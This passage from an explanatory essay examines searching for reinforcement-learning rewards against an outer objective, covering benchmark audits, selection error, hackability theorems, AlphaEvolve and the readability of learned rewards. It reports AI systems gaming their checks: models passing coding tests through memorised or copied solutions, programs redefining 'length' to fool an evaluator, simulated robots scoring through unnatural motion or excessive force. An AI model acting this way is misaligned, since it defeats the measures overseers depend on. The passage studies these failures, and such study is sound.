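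OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what this review missed. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, working solutions failed because the tests required particular implementation details. In one case, the tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't include. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

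The auditors picked problems that a model kept failing, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% or so of the 500 are flawed. Choosing problems this way also makes it easier to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones.

Passing the tests could also be misleading. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software, so its pass partly reflected what it had seen in training.

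OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

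By then, the best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that an incomplete solution can pass, a kind of fault that a search could exploit. The engineers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the AI agents found. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

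These tests took little effort to run, but validating them in the two audits took more than 2,000 individual reviews by engineers, on top of the original review. Many of the faults arose because the projects' developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after long discussion, and the benchmarks later used them to judge every possible fix.

Defenders of reward search can also cite the audits. The faults were in written code that other people could inspect, and once the auditors had found them, they could explain exactly what was wrong. OpenAI says such faults have recently become easier to detect because AI models can now examine tests and attempted solutions in depth. But the first audit relied on capable models to show where to look. When weak agents fail a test, their weakness is the likely explanation, so a designer may be unable to find some faults in an objective until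 the agents are good.

### Tasks that suit a short objective

The claim that outer objectives are simpler and easier to check is most convincing where the rules of the task already define success. Chess has such rules, and so does Hungry-Thirsty. Mathematics problems with known answers come close. Gehrmann points out that grading them largely comes down to comparing the model's answer with the correct one, which takes far less than judging an essay. (Someone who cares about the reasoning would need more, because a faulty argument can reach the right number.)

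An objective is also easier to check if it covers one narrow quality. Gehrmann notes that evaluation metrics tend to be narrow in this way and benefit from clear, shared definitions, while a reward model for a general-purpose language model has to score many kinds of task and reflect its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse. An outer objective for a general assistant would have to be similarly broad.

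Some agents must also succeed early in the search, as they did in navigation but not in standing up. Otherwise the designer has to decide how much credit to give for partial success.

Finally, the side effects have to be small or easy to count. A simulated walker can waste energy without harming anyone, but a real one wears out its joints, and a car shares the road with people who never agreed to its objective. For real-world tasks like these, a designer can still take the hints out of F, which makes it shorter than a hand-written training reward. But the preferences have to stay in, and the studies of driving suggest that choosing and weighing them is most of the designer's work.

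## What a stronger search does to a flawed outer objective

An agent may exploit a flaw in the outer objective, F, whether it trains on F directly or on a reward found by a search. Sorg's guarantee is that if F is among the candidate rewards, an agent trained on the optimal reward scores at least as well on F as one trained on F directly. A perfect search would therefore find high scores that direct training misses, including any that come from a flaw in F, but real searches fall well short of this.

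### Objectives too sparse to exploit

A flawed sparse objective may do little harm because the agent never learns to score on it. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 1 point if its dirt sensor reads zero at the end of the day, and nothing otherwise. It can earn the point by cleaning the house or by parking so that a curtain covers the sensor. If the curtain trick takes one particular sequence of 15 moves, with four options for each move, a robot that moves at random finds it about once in a billion attempts. In a million attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding the trick.

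A learned dense reward can remove this protection. One candidate reward might happen to pay the robot for going near curtains. The robot then covers its sensor, scores 1 on F, and the search keeps that reward. (Some protection remains, because a search in which every agent scores 0 has nothing to select.)

Other errors stay harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that in policy-gradient training, behaviour that scores below the agent's initial average generally doesn't become more likely. A mistaken score below that average is therefore usually harmless, unless the behaviour was actually the best available. A reward search wouldn't favour such behaviour either, because an agent that adopted it would do badly on F. The search does expose errors where F wrongly gives a high score to behaviour that direct training never reaches.

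In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) measured how much a searched reward can help with a sparse task. The agents moved through small grid worlds with keys and doors. Each candidate reward consisted of 12 numbers, which set how much the agent earned for seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. Metoyer tried 120 candidates with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates and shifts towards the best ones, and another 120 at random. On the UnlockPickup task, agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in none of 20 runs. When Metoyer added the reward chosen by CMA-ES, agents succeeded in 8 of 20.

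In that experiment, success was what the experimenter wanted, so the search only helped. But help with exploring, or a better learning algorithm, could make an exploit learnable in the same way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention an agent in the HalfCheetah simulation that learned to cartwheel and outscored earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. A search too weak to find exploits may also prevent useful learning, since a robot that can't learn to cover its sensor may not learn to clean either.

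### The best of a few hundred

When agents can already learn from F, the comparison may reverse. Direct training uses F throughout learning, and a meta-gradient method uses it every time it updates the reward. A search that compares finished agents uses F only to score each candidate, and may not try many. The searches in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mostly train 40 agents each, while Eureka trains about 80 in one run and 400 across five runs.

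A simple calculation illustrates what this much selection does. Suppose each candidate reward produces an agent with

F = U + error

where U, its value on the intended goal, and the error are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0 and variance 1. F then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 80 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 400 lies 2.97 above it. The winner's expected score on F is therefore 3.43 with 80 candidates and 4.20 with 400.

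How much of that is real follows from the standard formula for two independent normal parts:

E[U | F] = F × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(error)) = F / 2

Half of each gain is error. The winner's expected U is 1.72 with 80 candidates and 2.10 with 400, so the larger search still helps the designer. But the gap between the winner's expected U and what selecting on U itself would have achieved grows from 0.71 to 0.87. If the error had four times the variance of U, only a fifth of each gain would be an increase in U.

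The calculation treats candidates as independent draws. Evolutionary searches build on earlier winners, so they can apply more pressure than the same number of independent draws would.

Something like this happened in Metoyer's experiment. The three best rewards from CMA-ES had success rates, averaged over training, of 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676 in the search, which used three training runs per task. On ten fresh runs per task, the rates fell to 0.587, 0.596 and 0.497. But the three best rewards from random search improved on fresh runs, which selection error alone wouldn't explain. Metoyer suggests that the different random seeds may account for both results.

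Fresh runs expose this kind of error because it comes from noise in the measurements. They don't expose an error in F itself, such as one that lets an agent score well on every run by covering its dirt sensor.

### Rare, large errors

Assuming normally distributed errors is optimistic, because very large errors almost never occur under that distribution. They are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x². The largest error is then typically about 9 among 80 candidates and about 20 among 400, while the highest U rises only from 2.4 to 3.0. The search therefore usually selects the candidate with the largest error, and because that error is unrelated to the candidate's U, the candidate tends to be no better than average on the intended goal. As the search grows, the expected U of the selected candidate falls back towards 0, the same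 as for a random choice.

A simpler version with exact numbers keeps the normal errors, but one candidate in 200 produces an agent that exploits F. That agent scores 20 on F, and its U is 0.

| Candidates | Expected U with normal errors only | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected U with rare exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 5% | 1.03 |
| 40 | 1.53 | 18% | 1.25 |
| 80 | 1.72 | 33% | 1.15 |
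| 400 | 2.10 | 87% | 0.28 |

With rare exploits, the designer would do better to stop at 40 candidates than to go on to 400. If the exploit is harmful, as with the robot's policy C, stopping early matters even more. (A score of 20 among agents that otherwise reach about 4 is suspicious, so somebody who looked might catch it.)

Nobody seems to have measured which kind of error is typical of outer objectives in reward search, but there are reasons to expect large errors at the extremes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a language model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training, where the evaluator's scores become unreliable. A hand-written formula could fail similarly if its designer considered only ordinary behaviour. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the written and true rewards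 rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. They also cite a study in which researchers deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

Assuming independence is also optimistic, because improving what F measures may worsen what it leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into the uncovered qualities than the designer would want, and usually puts in less.

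Suppose a robot has an hour to divide between removing dirt and taking care. The two matter equally, and each improves with the square root of the time spent on it, so the best split is 30 minutes each. If the robot gives care half the weight of dirt removal, it spends 12 minutes on care. If it gives care a tenth of the weight, it spends about 36 seconds. The theorem compares the agent with the ideal split, so it doesn't imply that optimising F makes the agent worse than an untrained one.

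### When raising one objective can't lower another

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can be certain that improving an agent on a proxy, here F, will never make it worse on the true reward, here U. Write J_F(π) and J_U(π) for a policy's expected score on each. The two are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_F(π) < J_F(π′) and J_U(π) > J_U(π′)

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so F may ignore some distinctions that matter to the designer.

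In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth twice as much to the owner. A shorter objective can therefore be safe, but only if the combined value of what it omits is small enough.

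That works because the robot chooses among a few fixed plans. The main theorem covers sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction and stay within the set. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, that every state can be reached, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also applies to the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones.

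Two objectives can rank a set of options in the same order but rank random mixtures of them differently. Suppose a robot can stay in its dock, clean the hall or clean the whole house. These score 0, 1 and 10 on U and 0, 5 and 10 on F, so both objectives rank them in the same order. If the robot cleans the whole house on a random 30% of days and stays in its dock on the others, it averages 3 on both. Cleaning the hall every day is better than this on F, where it scores 5, but worse on U, where it scores 1.

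Finite sets of policies are the exception. If at least two policies in the set differ in how often they visit states and take actions there, then for every reward function there is another that is unhackable with respect to it, doesn't rank the policies identically, and doesn't give them all the same score. A search that compares 80 finished agents chooses from a finite set, but the theorem shows only that some unhackable objective exists for those agents. The designer still has to write F before knowing what they will do.

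The designer's F could easily fail this test and still be useful. In the calculation with normal errors, F and U rank a quarter of all pairs differently, or roughly 790 of the 3,160 pairs among eighty agents, yet picking the best agent on F raised expected U by 1.72. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general point that we can't tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is good or bad. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts disagreements about behaviour that training is very unlikely to produce, such as an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

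The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee. It doesn't say how often a search will do harm.

### What AlphaEvolve's users found

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studies AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that runs a much larger search. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a computer program repeatedly, and scores every version with an evaluation function that the user supplies and the system can't modify. It searches over programs, not rewards, so the study is evidence about reward search only by analogy, with the evaluation function in the role of F.

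Eleven mathematicians used the system on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Before each launch, a critique agent checked the setup for known ways to cheat. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the agent caught common cheats effectively, but programs still commonly exploited the evaluation function during the search. One user reported that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In another case, a program defined a new type of list for which "length" meant something different.

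The mathematicians often started with short exploratory runs, watched what happened, and restarted with a corrected function. One problem was to cover a set of points with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. The score was too sparse for the search to make progress, because it did not measure whether attempts were getting closer to a solution. A team member suggested giving credit for covering most of the points. The mathematician replied that covering 99% was very different from covering 100%, so they discussed a high penalty for any missed point. Partial credit also lets a search score without solving the problem, as AutoRL's humanoid did by kneeling.

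This is good evidence that checking an objective in advance doesn't catch every flaw, even when the users are experts and can check results precisely. It is weaker evidence about reward search. A single AlphaEvolve run can generate tens of thousands of programs, many times more candidates than the reward searches described above tried. The evaluation function also scores each program directly, whereas a candidate reward affects F only through the agent it trains, so a reward search normally couldn't redefine "length". Bäuerle and colleagues, who work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, report interviews and usage records but not how often exploitation occurred.

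### Tests on a separate measure

To test whether a search exploits F, researchers need a second measure of the intended goal that the search never uses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimised language models against one learned reward model and scored the results with a second, held-out one. The gap between the two scores measured how far the language model was exploiting the first reward model. But the researchers trained directly on the flawed reward and did not search over rewards.

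*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comes closest to answering this question for reward search. It compares eight methods that use language models to write rewards, six published and two new, on simulated robot tasks. Two of its authors watched videos of the agents and rated whether each agent had done the task and whether it had done so naturally.

On simple robot-arm tasks, the raters' judgments of whether the agent had done the task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's own score. The correlation was only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids. Nine of the 67 trained humanoids earned more than 75% of the environment's built-in reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned about as much, which shows that the flaw was in the benchmark's reward and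 was not just an odd result of training.

In the other example, a robot that scratches a simulated patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but badly on a separate reward meant to capture human preferences. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

These results show that agents trained on rewards found by search can do well on a written measure and badly on the intended goal, but not that search pressure caused the gap. Some of the methods never used the benchmark's score during the search, yet none of those tested on the humanoid and assistive tasks was consistently both successful and natural. The main results also include no comparable ratings for agents trained directly on the benchmark's reward. The researchers hypothesize that the gap will widen as the methods get stronger unless designers add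 naturalness to the objective or the feedback.

Another test replaced a good outer objective with a worse one. In *PCGRLLM* (2025), a language model wrote rewards for agents that create video-game content. When the model also scored the results, replacing a hand-written measure, performance fell by 0.211 in one version of the search and 0.056 in another. The researchers attribute the drop to inaccurate scores, which steered the search in poor directions.

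Other results are more encouraging. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* reports a search guided by a model's preferences between agents and by feedback from one person. The search never used race placings, but it produced an agent that performed similarly to GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward designed by experts. Human judges preferred the agents from the formula-guided version of REvolve to those trained on expert-designed rewards. Selecting among about a hundred candidates with an imperfect formula therefore seems to have brought the agents closer to what people wanted, as the calculation with normal errors would suggest.

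No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to make the full comparison, which would train some agents directly on a flawed outer objective, train others on rewards found by searching against it, and score both groups on a separate measure of the intended goal. Even meta-gradient methods, which apply pressure from F most often, don't seem to have been tested this way.

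## Whether people can read a learned reward

A designer with no second measure of the intended goal, U, might hope to catch mistakes by reading the training reward, r. Critics of reward search say this is hard when an algorithm has chosen the reward. The difficulty depends on the reward's form and on what the reader wants to know. It is easier to see what r rewards than to predict what an agent trained on it will do.

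### Numbers and evolved programs

The best reward for Hungry-Thirsty had four numbers, and anyone who knows that thirst prevents eating can explain them. BARFI's learned weights vary from state to state, but on a small grid people can draw them as a map. A few weights on named terms, as in AutoRL, are also easy to read if the reader knows how large each term usually gets, because a weight of 10 hardly matters on a term that never exceeds 0.001.

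Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for Hungry-Thirsty rewards with PushGP, which evolves programs and can in principle express any computable function. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the evolved reward beat the best one from the 2009 search, which had tried only a coarse grid of values. Adding the agent's position made the result slightly better. Adding two or four irrelevant variables, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, slowed the search relatively little.

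This flexibility makes the rewards harder to read, because a program that receives the agent's position can reward it for standing in a corner, which a table of four numbers for hunger and thirst can't do. Niekum reports how well the evolved rewards worked but doesn't print any of them, so the paper offers no evidence on how readable they were.

### Eureka

Language models write rewards as ordinary code, with named variables and comments. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known system of this kind, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes. That code included the available variables, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. GPT-4 also got general tips on writing rewards, but no templates or examples for the task.

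GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards. The computer trains an agent on each one and scores the agent with the benchmark's task metric, F, which serves as the outer objective. For opening a cabinet, F is 1 if the drawer is open by more than 0.39 and 0 otherwise.

GPT-4 then receives the best candidate and a written report on its training, which Ma and colleagues call *reward reflection*. The report lists the values of F and of each term in the reward at intervals during training. It also includes advice, for example that a term whose value barely changes may need rescaling, rewriting or removing. In one case, a humanoid's reward for speed grew from about 1 to over 200 while its reward for posture stayed near 3.3, so GPT-4 rescaled both. When the report contained only F, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

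GPT-4 uses the report to write 16 new candidates. A run has five such rounds. The researchers did five runs per task and kept the candidate with the highest F.

The researchers compared these rewards with expert-written rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 tasks from another, in which two robot hands work together. The average improvement was 52%, after they capped a few extreme scores. They used training settings tuned for the human rewards, which makes the result more convincing. But they used F both to select Eureka's rewards and to score the comparison, so this is evidence about training-reward error only.

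Ma and colleagues also measured how similar the Eureka and human rewards were on the nine tasks by correlating them across the steps that agents experienced while training on the Eureka reward. Most correlations were weak, a few were negative, and they tended to be lower on harder tasks.

One of the negatively correlated rewards (−0.30) is for the cabinet task. In symbols, its code computes

r = 1/(1 + 20d) + exp(−20(l + f)) + exp(20x)

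Here d is the distance from the gripper to the drawer handle, l and f are the distances from the two fingers to the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open. The first two terms reward the robot for approaching and grasping the handle, and neither can exceed 1. The third rewards opening the drawer. It is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,440 at x = 0.39, so it becomes much larger than the other two as the drawer opens.

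Compared with training on F directly, this reward improved the score by about 12 times as much as the human reward did. (A gain this large isn't reliable. When Cardenoso and Caarls later ran Eureka ten times on a cabinet task, even its best run did worse than the default reward.)

Anyone with a calculator can work out which behavior this reward favors. Ma and colleagues say that human reward functions are often less interpretable than Eureka's, and they removed surplus variables from the human code before giving it to GPT-4. In one human-written reward for pouring from a kettle, two variables with "reward" in their names hold distances, which the formula subtracts. So learned rewards aren't always harder to read than hand-written ones.

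### How readable code misleads

Names and comments can give a false impression of what code does. In another example that Ma and colleagues print, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added a term called "angular_velocity_penalty" and explained that it penalised high rotation speeds, meaning those above 5. But the formula for speeds v above 5 is

penalty = exp(−10(v − 5))

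This shrinks as the object turns faster:

| Speed of rotation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.00005 |

The robot hand gets a large penalty, relative to the rest of the reward's maximum of 1, when the object turns slightly too fast, but almost no penalty when it turns much too fast. A reader who trusted the name would believe the hand was penalized for high speeds. The score on F still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though each score came from a single training run, so the rise may be chance.

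A similar mistake occurs in a reward that outperformed the human one on the same task. Its "distance_reward" term is meant to keep the fingertips near the object, but because of how the code applies a cut-off, a fingertip farther away than 0.1 earns the maximum, while one at 0.05 earns about 0.61. A separate penalty for distant fingertips partly makes up for this. The search was not set up to correct either formula, since F measures only whether the hand turns the object correctly.

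Reward code can do exactly what its names suggest and still mislead readers about what the designer values, because an optimal reward also compensates for the learner's limits. For instance, the best worm-hunting reward put far more weight on novelty than on eating, and Sorg's fishing reward penalised the outcome its designer valued most.

### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network has no named terms to read, so researchers test how its output changes when they change the input. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that interpreting a learned reward may still be easier than interpreting a policy. They expect goals to stay fairly simple while agents' ways of achieving them get more complicated. Similarly, a passenger on the way to an airport can know where the driver is going without being able to predict the turns.

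The argument is weaker for rewards found by a search, because such a reward can include information about how to reach the goal as well as the goal itself. For instance, the reward in Gupta and colleagues' proof contained the long-run value of every action. Michaud and colleagues studied an easier case, networks trained to reproduce a known reward.

In their main experiment, an agent moved through a small grid, shown as an 11×11 greyscale image. A goal block appeared in one of two corners, and reaching it earned 1. The network received images from before and after each move. The researchers calculated how sensitive its output was to each pixel, a method that produces a *saliency map*. The output depended mostly on the image after the move, but the true reward also needs the earlier image, because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. They suspected that the network simply gave 1 whenever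 no goal was visible, so they tested it on images they had made by hand:

| Image made by hand | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | below 0 |

So the network had learned the wrong rule, even though it had trained on correct rewards and matched them closely in its original environment. But agents trained on its rewards did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals, where its output changed a lot but the same behaviour was still best. Michaud and colleagues say the network would fail if some object removed all the goals, because it would reward the agent for going to that object.

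They also examined networks for two Atari games. Each network received four 84×84 images. In Breakout, the output depended mainly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, it depended mainly on the score display, which changed when the player earned points. Without the display, the Seaquest network's output became much noisier, although agents could still learn from it.

These methods found real mistakes at a small scale, but they also flagged changes that made little difference to behaviour. Michaud and colleagues warn that the methods could give people a false sense of security because they aren't guaranteed to find every problem.

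Designers could use a more readable form than a neural network, such as a decision tree, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance. Networks that take in the agent's whole history are even harder to inspect, because the same state can earn different rewards depending on what happened before.

### Simplifying and comparing rewards

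Some of a reward's complexity may come from shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove this shaping before people inspect the reward. They add a potential-based shaping term and search for the potential Φ that makes the result as simple as possible, for example by bringing most rewards close to zero. In the earlier corridor example, the right potential would cancel every +1 and −1 that the hints added.

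On a 10×10 grid, simplification recovered something close to the original reward even after Jenner and Gleave had disguised it with random shaping. It worked less well on rewards that algorithms had learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between runs, which stayed noisy. They concluded that this noise was probably real error, since potential-based shaping couldn't account for it. In mountain car, simplification made learned rewards considerably clearer, but some noise remained.

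Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that two rewards with the same best policy can still train different agents. This is a drawback for reward search, which may have chosen a reward for exactly the shaping that the method removes. The simplified reward shows which policy would be best for an unlimited agent, which may differ from what the real agent learns.

Another approach is to measure how far a learned reward is from one that people already understand. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, which needs no training run. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

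C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The expectation is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping lowers the first term by Φ(s), it raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two cancel. The other terms remove the rest of the shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

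D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

D is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The correlations in the Eureka experiments omit the standardising step, so even two negatively correlated rewards may favour the same behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if two rewards are close enough, the best policy for one also does well on the other, even in a new environment. The most it can lose is

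16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward used for judging. K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those the best policies will encounter, and it is at least 1. At γ = 0.99, the loss could be up to 1,600 times K‖R‖D, so the guarantee is useful only for very small distances. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no metric of EPIC's type is *sound*, which would require a small distance to guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

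A large EPIC distance doesn't show that a reward is bad, either. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment where actions have no effect, so any two rewards lead to equally good behaviour. Sorg's fishing reward is a more practical example, because EPIC's guarantee concerns the best policies and Sorg's agents couldn't learn theirs in time.

### Learned update rules

A search can also leave the reward alone and change how the agent learns from it. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a Google DeepMind system called DiscoRL that does this. Reinforcement learning normally uses an equation to turn rewards into changes in the policy, but DiscoRL uses a neural network instead. The network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards, and defines the loss that the agent minimises.

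Many agents, each in its own environment, share this network. The search uses meta-gradients to adjust the network to improve the agents' performance. After training on 57 Atari games, the network could train new agents in other sets of games without further adjustment. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks.

This search produces no separate reward to read. The environment still supplies rewards, such as points in a game, but the network determines how the agent responds to them. Oh and colleagues did find that some of the agents' extra predictions, which have no preset meaning, carried information about large future rewards. A designer could learn much more from a written equation.

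Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared different forms of learned algorithm and gave each a rating:

| Form | Readability | Ability to handle complex algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | bad | best |
| Formula fitted to a neural network | medium | bad |
| Code written by a language model | good | medium |

The readability ratings are the researchers' subjective judgments of learning algorithms, not rewards. The fitted formulas lost clarity because they contained many unexplained constants. When an algorithm had many inputs, the language model couldn't use them all effectively, and many of its proposals caused errors. Goldie and colleagues didn't try to fit formulas to algorithms with memory, because tracking about 20 inputs over 20 steps would have required more than 380 variables. If rewards follow the same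 pattern, the most readable forms will be hardest to use on the most complicated tasks.

### Testing the agent instead

Defenders of reward search can reply that nobody needs to read r, because it is a tool for training. Once training is over, the designer can discard it and test the agent on F. This also avoids a common problem with judging a reward by the agent it trains. Gleave and colleagues point out that a reward that correctly describes a person's preferences can look wrong because training failed. In a reward search, rejecting such a reward is correct, because the reward's purpose is to train the agent and the agent can't learn from it.

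But tests cover only the situations people try. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the agent's reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent passes every test in which A is available, but if A later becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the worst outcome. Tests also cannot rule out rare failures. If a cleaning robot breaks no vases in 1,000 randomly chosen rooms, it could still break them in about 0.3% of such rooms (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and the rate could be much higher in rooms of a different kind.

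Testing on F also can't reveal what F leaves out. Reading r may not help much with that, because a designer who would notice a missing vase penalty in r could notice it more easily in F, which is usually shorter. Watching the agent may work better. Ma and colleagues had a person watch Eureka's running humanoid and describe in everyday language what to improve, without having to read the reward code. GPT-4 then used this feedback to revise the reward. The new agent ran slightly slower, but most of the 20 students who compared videos preferred it to the one with the best score on F.

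Reading a learned reward is more useful for deciding what to test. Michaud and colleagues found the mistake in their grid-world network after the saliency map led them to try images with no goal. Anyone who works through the formula for Eureka's rotation penalty will know to test the robot hand at speeds well above 5.

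## Whether a learned reward still works in new environments and for new agents

A learned reward can fail with a new agent or environment even when the outer objective, F, matches the intended goal exactly. The search selects a reward because one kind of agent, trained with it in one set of environments, scored well on F, and a different agent or environment may need a different reward.

After the search, a learned reward can cause new trouble only if the agent keeps learning from it after deployment or people reuse it to train new agents. Even if the designer discards the reward and deploys the finished agent unchanged, the agent's habits may still suit the new environment badly.

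### Fish-or-Bait

Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows that a reward can suit only a narrow set of conditions. The agents could eat worms or take the time to learn to fish, and the designer always valued fish more.

Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length. Each candidate assigned one number to having just eaten a fish, one to having just eaten a worm, and one to all other times. For lifetimes up to about 12,000 steps, the best reward was slightly positive for worms and zero for fish. Between lifetimes of 25,000 and 26,000 steps, the best reward switched from penalising fish to penalising worms.

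Sorg also compared the best reward for 25,000 steps with the best one for 26,000. Agents trained on the first soon settled beside the worms and earned about 0.04 per step. Agents trained on the second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, then earned faster and caught up at around 26,000. These figures allow a rough estimate of what each reward would earn over other lifetimes, if both agents kept up a steady rate:

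| Lifetime in steps | Score with the reward tuned for 25,000 | Score with the reward tuned for 26,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 480 | about 0 |
| 20,000 | 800 | 590 |
| 26,000 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,820 |

A designer who reused the worm reward for agents that live 50,000 steps would lose about 30% of the available score. (Sorg notes that one can treat the lifetime as part of either the environment or the designer's objective. The values of worms and fish stay the same in both cases.)

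Changing the learner also changes the best reward. Sorg's agents normally took a random action 10% of the time. When he raised that rate, agents had more trouble carrying a worm to the fish without eating it, so they needed longer lifetimes for fishing to be worthwhile.

Searching over a mixture of conditions helps, but the reward with the best average can be worse for some agents. Suppose half the agents live 20,000 steps and half live 50,000. Of the two rewards in the table, the fishing reward has the higher average, at about 1,710 against 1,400 for the worm reward. But the short-lived agents earn about a quarter less than they would with the worm reward.

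### What stays the same between environments

In Hungry-Thirsty, the reward function found by the search captured what all the worlds had in common, and each agent learned the rest. Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested the same idea with two boxes placed in random corners of a grid. Closed boxes contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box.

In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward still encouraged agents to open them. A hungry agent lost 0.05 reward on most steps, but only 0.01 when a box was half open. Agents therefore learned the way to the boxes before food appeared in them.

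The same reward would handicap the agent in a world where the boxes never contained food, because the agent would always have an incentive to open them. A potential-based shaping term would do less lasting damage because, as Singh and colleagues point out, its influence disappears as the agent learns, whereas the reward for opening boxes remains for the agent's whole life.

Rewards for novelty have a similar weakness. Metoyer describes an experiment in which researchers gave curiosity-driven agents a television and let them change the channel. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, although some still learned the task.

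### A reward with a memory

A reward can adapt to new conditions if it depends on what has happened so far. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) computed the training reward with a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. Its input was the agent's whole history, including every state, action and task reward. The agent learned only from the reward this network produced.

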